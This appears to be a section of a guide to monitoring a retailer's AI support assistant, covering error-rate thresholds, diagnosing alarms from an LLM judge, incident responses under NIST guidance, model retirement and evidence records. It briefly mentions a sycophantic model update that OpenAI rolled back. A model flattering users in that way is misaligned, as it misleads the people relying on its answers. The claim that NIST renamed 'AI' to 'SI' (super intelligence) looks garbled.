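
| Figure | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the interval | The retailer must show that the system is good enough | Give the assistant a new task only if the upper end is below 6.5% |
| The estimate | Acting wrongly and waiting wrongly cost about the same | Work first on the topic with the highest estimated error rate |
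| Lower end of the interval | The response is expensive and the errors are minor | Withdraw the assistant only if the lower end is above 6.5% |
| A single case | The failure is severe | Send all questions about recalls to staff at once |

With 20 wrong answers in 400, the estimate is 5% but the interval extends to 7.6%, so the retailer doesn't give the assistant the new task. This rule is demanding, because an assistant with a true error rate of 4% would fail it about 43% of the time with a sample of 400. With 64 wrong answers in 1,600 reviews, which is an error rate of 4%, the upper end falls to 5.1%. Using the lower end to decide when to withdraw the assistant is just as demanding, because reviewers would have to find at least 36 wrong answers in 400 before the retailer withdrew it.

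A single severe case should lead to a response that the retailer can repeat often. The assistant gives about 20 severe wrong answers a week, so a rule that shut it down after each one would keep it offline permanently. Sending recall questions to staff stops the assistant from giving dangerous answers about recalls and leaves the rest of the service running.

### Diagnosing an alarm

When the flag rate rises, three other measurements narrow down the cause:

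| Fixed-prompt score | Input mix | Reviewed error rate | Likely cause | What to do first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Same | Higher | The deployed system has changed | Compare versions and consider a rollback |
| Worse | Same | Same | The change affects questions that customers rarely ask, or the test's grading has changed | Read the answers that changed and regrade the old ones |
| Worse | Changed | Higher | The system and the questions have both changed | Compare error rates topic by topic |
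| Worse | Changed | Same | A decline on some topics, hidden by more easy questions | Compare error rates topic by topic |
| Same | Changed | Higher | Customers are asking more about things the assistant handles badly | Improve or restrict those topics |
| Same | Changed | Same | The new questions set off more false alarms | Measure the false alarm rate by topic |
| Same | Same | Higher | A fault that the prompts don't cover, an outdated policy page or stricter reviewers | Read the wrong answers and have reviewers regrade old ones |
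| Same | Same | Same | The validator or judge has changed | Run it again on stored answers |

"Same" means only that the retailer found no change, and a small sample can easily miss one. A change in the judge can also lower the fixed-prompt score if the judge grades that test too.

### A week at 8.75%

Suppose the retailer's validator is an LLM judge, and its weekly flag rate has risen from 8% to 8.75%, or from 4,000 flags to 4,375. The retailer can start with the cheapest checks:

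1. Rule out chance. The rise is more than four standard errors, even allowing for similar answers within a conversation.
2. Look in the version log for a new model, prompt, help page or judge.
3. Run today's judge on 10,000 of last week's answers. It flagged about 800 of them last week. If it now flags 875, the judge has changed, since the answers are the same. At the price Li gives for a strong judge, $0.00156 per call, this costs about $16.
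4. Recalculate the flag rate using last week's mix of topics.
5. Run the 500 fixed prompts.
6. Have people review about 220 of the flagged answers, which takes 11 hours.

Suppose the judge and the fixed-prompt score haven't changed, but refund questions have gone from 20% to 27.5% of the total, which explains the whole rise, as in the earlier example. The assistant is the same as before, but that alone isn't enough reason to close the investigation.

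But customers may still be getting more wrong answers. If the judge has the same catch rate and false alarm rate on every topic, its flag rates of 16% for refund answers and 6% for the rest imply that 14.7% of refund answers and 1.3% of the others are wrong. The extra refund questions then raise the overall error rate to 5%. Or refund answers may be no worse than the rest but set off more false alarms, in which case the error rate is still 4%.

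Reviewing the flagged answers can settle this. About 46% of the flags are correct if the error rate is 5%, and about 37% if it is still 4%. If reviewers find that 101 of the 220 answers are wrong, that is 46%, with an interval of 39% to 53%, so false alarms alone don't explain the rise. This check takes far fewer reviews than the 3,100 per period that stratified sampling would need, but it works only because the retailer has two explanations to compare and has already checked the judge. The retailer still needs its usual sample of passed answers, in case the judge is missing a new kind of error.

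A rollback wouldn't help here, because last month's assistant would be just as bad at refunds. The retailer could have staff check refund answers before customers see them. If a check costs $1 and a wrong answer costs $5, checking is worthwhile when an answer has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. Checking every refund answer would cost more than it saves, because only 14.7% are wrong. Checking only the flagged answers would be worthwhile, because about 73% of them are wrong. Checking those 2,200 answers would take 110 hours a week, cost $2,200 and prevent about $8,000 in losses.

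### Choosing a response

The *Manage* chapter of NIST's Playbook covers these decisions. In Manage 2.4, NIST asks an organisation to assign responsibility for bypassing or switching off all or part of a system that isn't performing as intended. NIST's reasons for a bypass or shutdown include a risk above the organisation's tolerance and a danger that nobody can fix in time.

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
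|---|---|---|
| Extra review | The cause is unclear and the errors are minor | Customers keep getting wrong answers in the meantime |
| Narrower scope | The errors are concentrated in one subject or action | More work for staff |
| Changed prompt | The assistant misreads a policy or lacks an instruction | The edit may damage other answers |
| Rollback to a pinned version | The fault began with a release | The retailer also loses the release's improvements |
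| Shutdown | Severe failures could occur on any subject | Staff have to handle 12,500 conversations a week |
| Notice to users | Customers have already received wrong answers | The retailer has to work out who they are |

A pinned version stays fixed under a dated name. The retailer has to pin the prompt, help pages and settings as well as the model, because restoring the old model with the new prompt produces an untested combination. But it shouldn't restore a help page with an outdated returns policy. An operator can also combine responses to an alarm, as OpenAI did when it changed the system prompt before rolling back the sycophantic update.

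The retailer can narrow the assistant's scope without dropping a subject. Abbas and colleagues note that a support assistant may draft the explanation of a refund without permission to issue the refund. Removing that permission prevents mistaken payments while customers still get answers. They also warn that a system close to its computing limit may handle extra load by cutting the text it reads or switching off a check, so the retailer needs spare capacity before adding checks during an incident.

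NIST also suggests, for Manage 2.4, keeping a backup system, preserving evidence, finding the root cause and setting conditions for switching a component back on. Teams should preserve the evidence before a rollback, which can overwrite the search index or settings that caused the fault. The retailer could require the assistant to pass both the fixed prompts and a fresh sample of 400 refund questions before it handles refunds again.

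Manage 4.1 calls for a monitoring plan that includes user feedback, appeals, overrides, incident response, recovery and change management. The retailer's plan should let customers have a person reconsider a refused refund, and it should name who can switch refunds off on a Sunday.

Under NIST's Manage 4.3, organisations should tell affected people about incidents and errors, and document how they tracked and recovered from them. If reviewers find an answer that wrongly gives 60 days for returns, the retailer should search the log for similar answers. It can then write to the customers who received them while they still have time to return their purchases, because a notice on the website would miss people who never visit it again.

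### What practitioners lack during an incident

Much of the guidance for such incidents doesn't exist yet. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a 2 November notice on report IR 8621, uses "SI" (super intelligence) where NIST used to write "AI". The report draws on a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants and examines gaps in preparing for and responding to incidents. NIST lists collecting evidence, sharing incident information and dividing responsibility between developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. It also plans to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

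That work may not help the retailer much. NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from the workshop, sets out plans for one set of guidance on attacks and another on misuse and malfunctions. The second will focus on harm, particularly to national security and public safety. It might cover bad advice about a recalled heater, but probably not a wrong returns deadline.

A written plan isn't enough either. The Future Society (2026) reports findings from a roundtable in Athens, including that organisations detect incidents too late and that their capacity to respond exists only on paper. The retailer can test its own plan by switching refunds off on a quiet morning and timing how long it takes. The test could reveal problems before a real incident, such as the only person with the password being on holiday.

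### When the provider retires or changes the model

A retailer that rents its model loses access to it when the provider retires it. Under Manage 3.1, NIST suggests applying the organisation's own risk tolerance to outside suppliers and having a contingency plan for important systems. It also lists warning signs, including irregular releases, sparse documentation and updates that don't work with older versions.

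With 60 days' notice, which is the minimum Anthropic promises for its public models, the retailer could follow a timetable like this:

- In the first two weeks, run the fixed prompts and several hundred recent customer questions on both models. Save the old model's answers, because nobody can generate more of them after it is gone.
- In the third and fourth weeks, adjust the prompt and recalibrate the judge on the new model's answers, since its catch rate may be different.
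- In the fifth and sixth weeks, give the new model 5% of conversations, or about 2,500 answers a week. Reviewing 550 answers from each model should reveal an error rate that has doubled from 4% to 8%.
- By day 45, move everyone over. The old model is then still available for about two weeks if something goes wrong.

If the provider changes the model without notice, the retailer has fewer options. It can save examples and send them to the provider, switch to a dated version if there is one, or move to a second model that it has already tested. If the second model's parameters are public and the retailer runs it itself, nobody else can change or retire it, but the retailer has to maintain the servers and may have to accept worse answers. A contract that requires notice of changes would help, but a small customer may not be able to get one.

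### How often to measure

Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked whether to measure on a schedule or in response to events. The retailer should do both, with scheduled runs to catch changes nobody told it about and an extra run whenever it changes something itself.

If a run costs C, faults occur k times a year, and each fault costs R per year while it lasts, the cheapest interval between runs is about √(2C/(kR)) years. This assumes that the first run after a fault begins will detect it.

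Suppose a run of the fixed prompts costs $20, and two faults a year each add 2,000 wrong answers a week, costing the retailer $10,000 a week. Including losses while faults go unnoticed, testing costs about $11,000 a year if done weekly, $8,700 if done daily and $6,500 if done every two days. More runs also mean more false alarms at $1,000 each, so the retailer should make the alarm harder to trigger when it tests more often. Extra runs save less when faults are smaller, because a set of 500 prompts often misses them.

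### Dividing the budget

Suppose the retailer can spend $1,000 a week on measurement, not counting the staff who check flagged answers before delivery. One reasonable split is:

| Use | Cost a week |
|---|---|
| LLM judge on all 50,000 answers | $80 |
| Three runs of the fixed prompts | $60 |
| Human review of 400 sampled answers | $400 |
| Second review of 60 of those answers | $60 |
| Human review of all 100 answers about recalled products | $100 |
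| Reserve for investigating alarms | $300 |

Human review takes most of the budget because one review costs as much as about 640 calls to the judge. Doubling the sample to 800 would cost another $400 and only reduce the margin of error from 1.3 points to 0.9. The reserve is probably more useful, since it pays for the 220 extra reviews in a week like the one above. In quiet weeks, the retailer can spend it on reviewing topics it hasn't examined recently.

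Spending more on monitoring the assistant can backfire if the retailer doesn't check the judge enough. Li's simulations included a judge that had become harsher. When the monitor checked this judge against 50 human-graded chatbot answers, one after every 20 live items, it wrongly identified the system as the source of the change in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 graded answers and a check after every five items, it never made this mistake. That design cost about 64% as much as running the strong judge on everything. A version costing 21% missed most real declines in the system.

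Some participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops said that organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. A smaller operator could start with rules in ordinary code and, each month, run the fixed prompts and review 100 randomly chosen outputs. These checks would miss small changes but would show whether the error rate was nearer 4% or 20%.

### The evidence file

An outsider who wants to judge this work, such as an auditor or a business customer, needs more than a chart of error rates. The retailer can keep these records together:

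| Record | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|
| Versions and dates of the model, prompt, help pages, settings, validator and judge | Whether a change in the results followed a change in the system |
| Sampling procedure, list of eligible answers, random seed and weights | Whether staff could have picked easy answers |
| Rubric, with every revision | Whether "wrong" meant the same thing all year |
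| Raw counts, including undecidable answers and reviewers' original grades | Whether the published error rate is correct |
| Intervals and the method behind them | How far chance could have moved the result |
| Thresholds and the date someone set them | Whether staff chose the limit after seeing the result |
| Every alarm, including false ones | How often the monitoring wastes time or misses a fault |
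| Decisions, reasons and the people responsible | Whether anyone acted, and how quickly |
| Known gaps | Which customers and failures the figures leave out |

For the week at 8.75%, the file would record the 4,375 flags, the unchanged judge, the rise in refund questions and the 101 wrong answers among 220. It would also record who decided to have staff check flagged refund answers, and when that decision was due for review. The file should record decisions to do nothing in the same detail. If the retailer accepts a higher error rate for a month because a better help page is coming, an outsider should be able to see who accepted it and whether the page arrived.

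A common format may eventually make these files easier to compare. Another presentation from NIST's May workshop describes ISO/IEC 25870, which covers the data to include when reporting AI incidents. Its developers have looked at existing systems for reporting security flaws, faulty medical devices and unsafe consumer products. Until such a format is widely used, the retailer can test its file by checking that a colleague from another department can use it to recalculate one month's error rate and interval without help.
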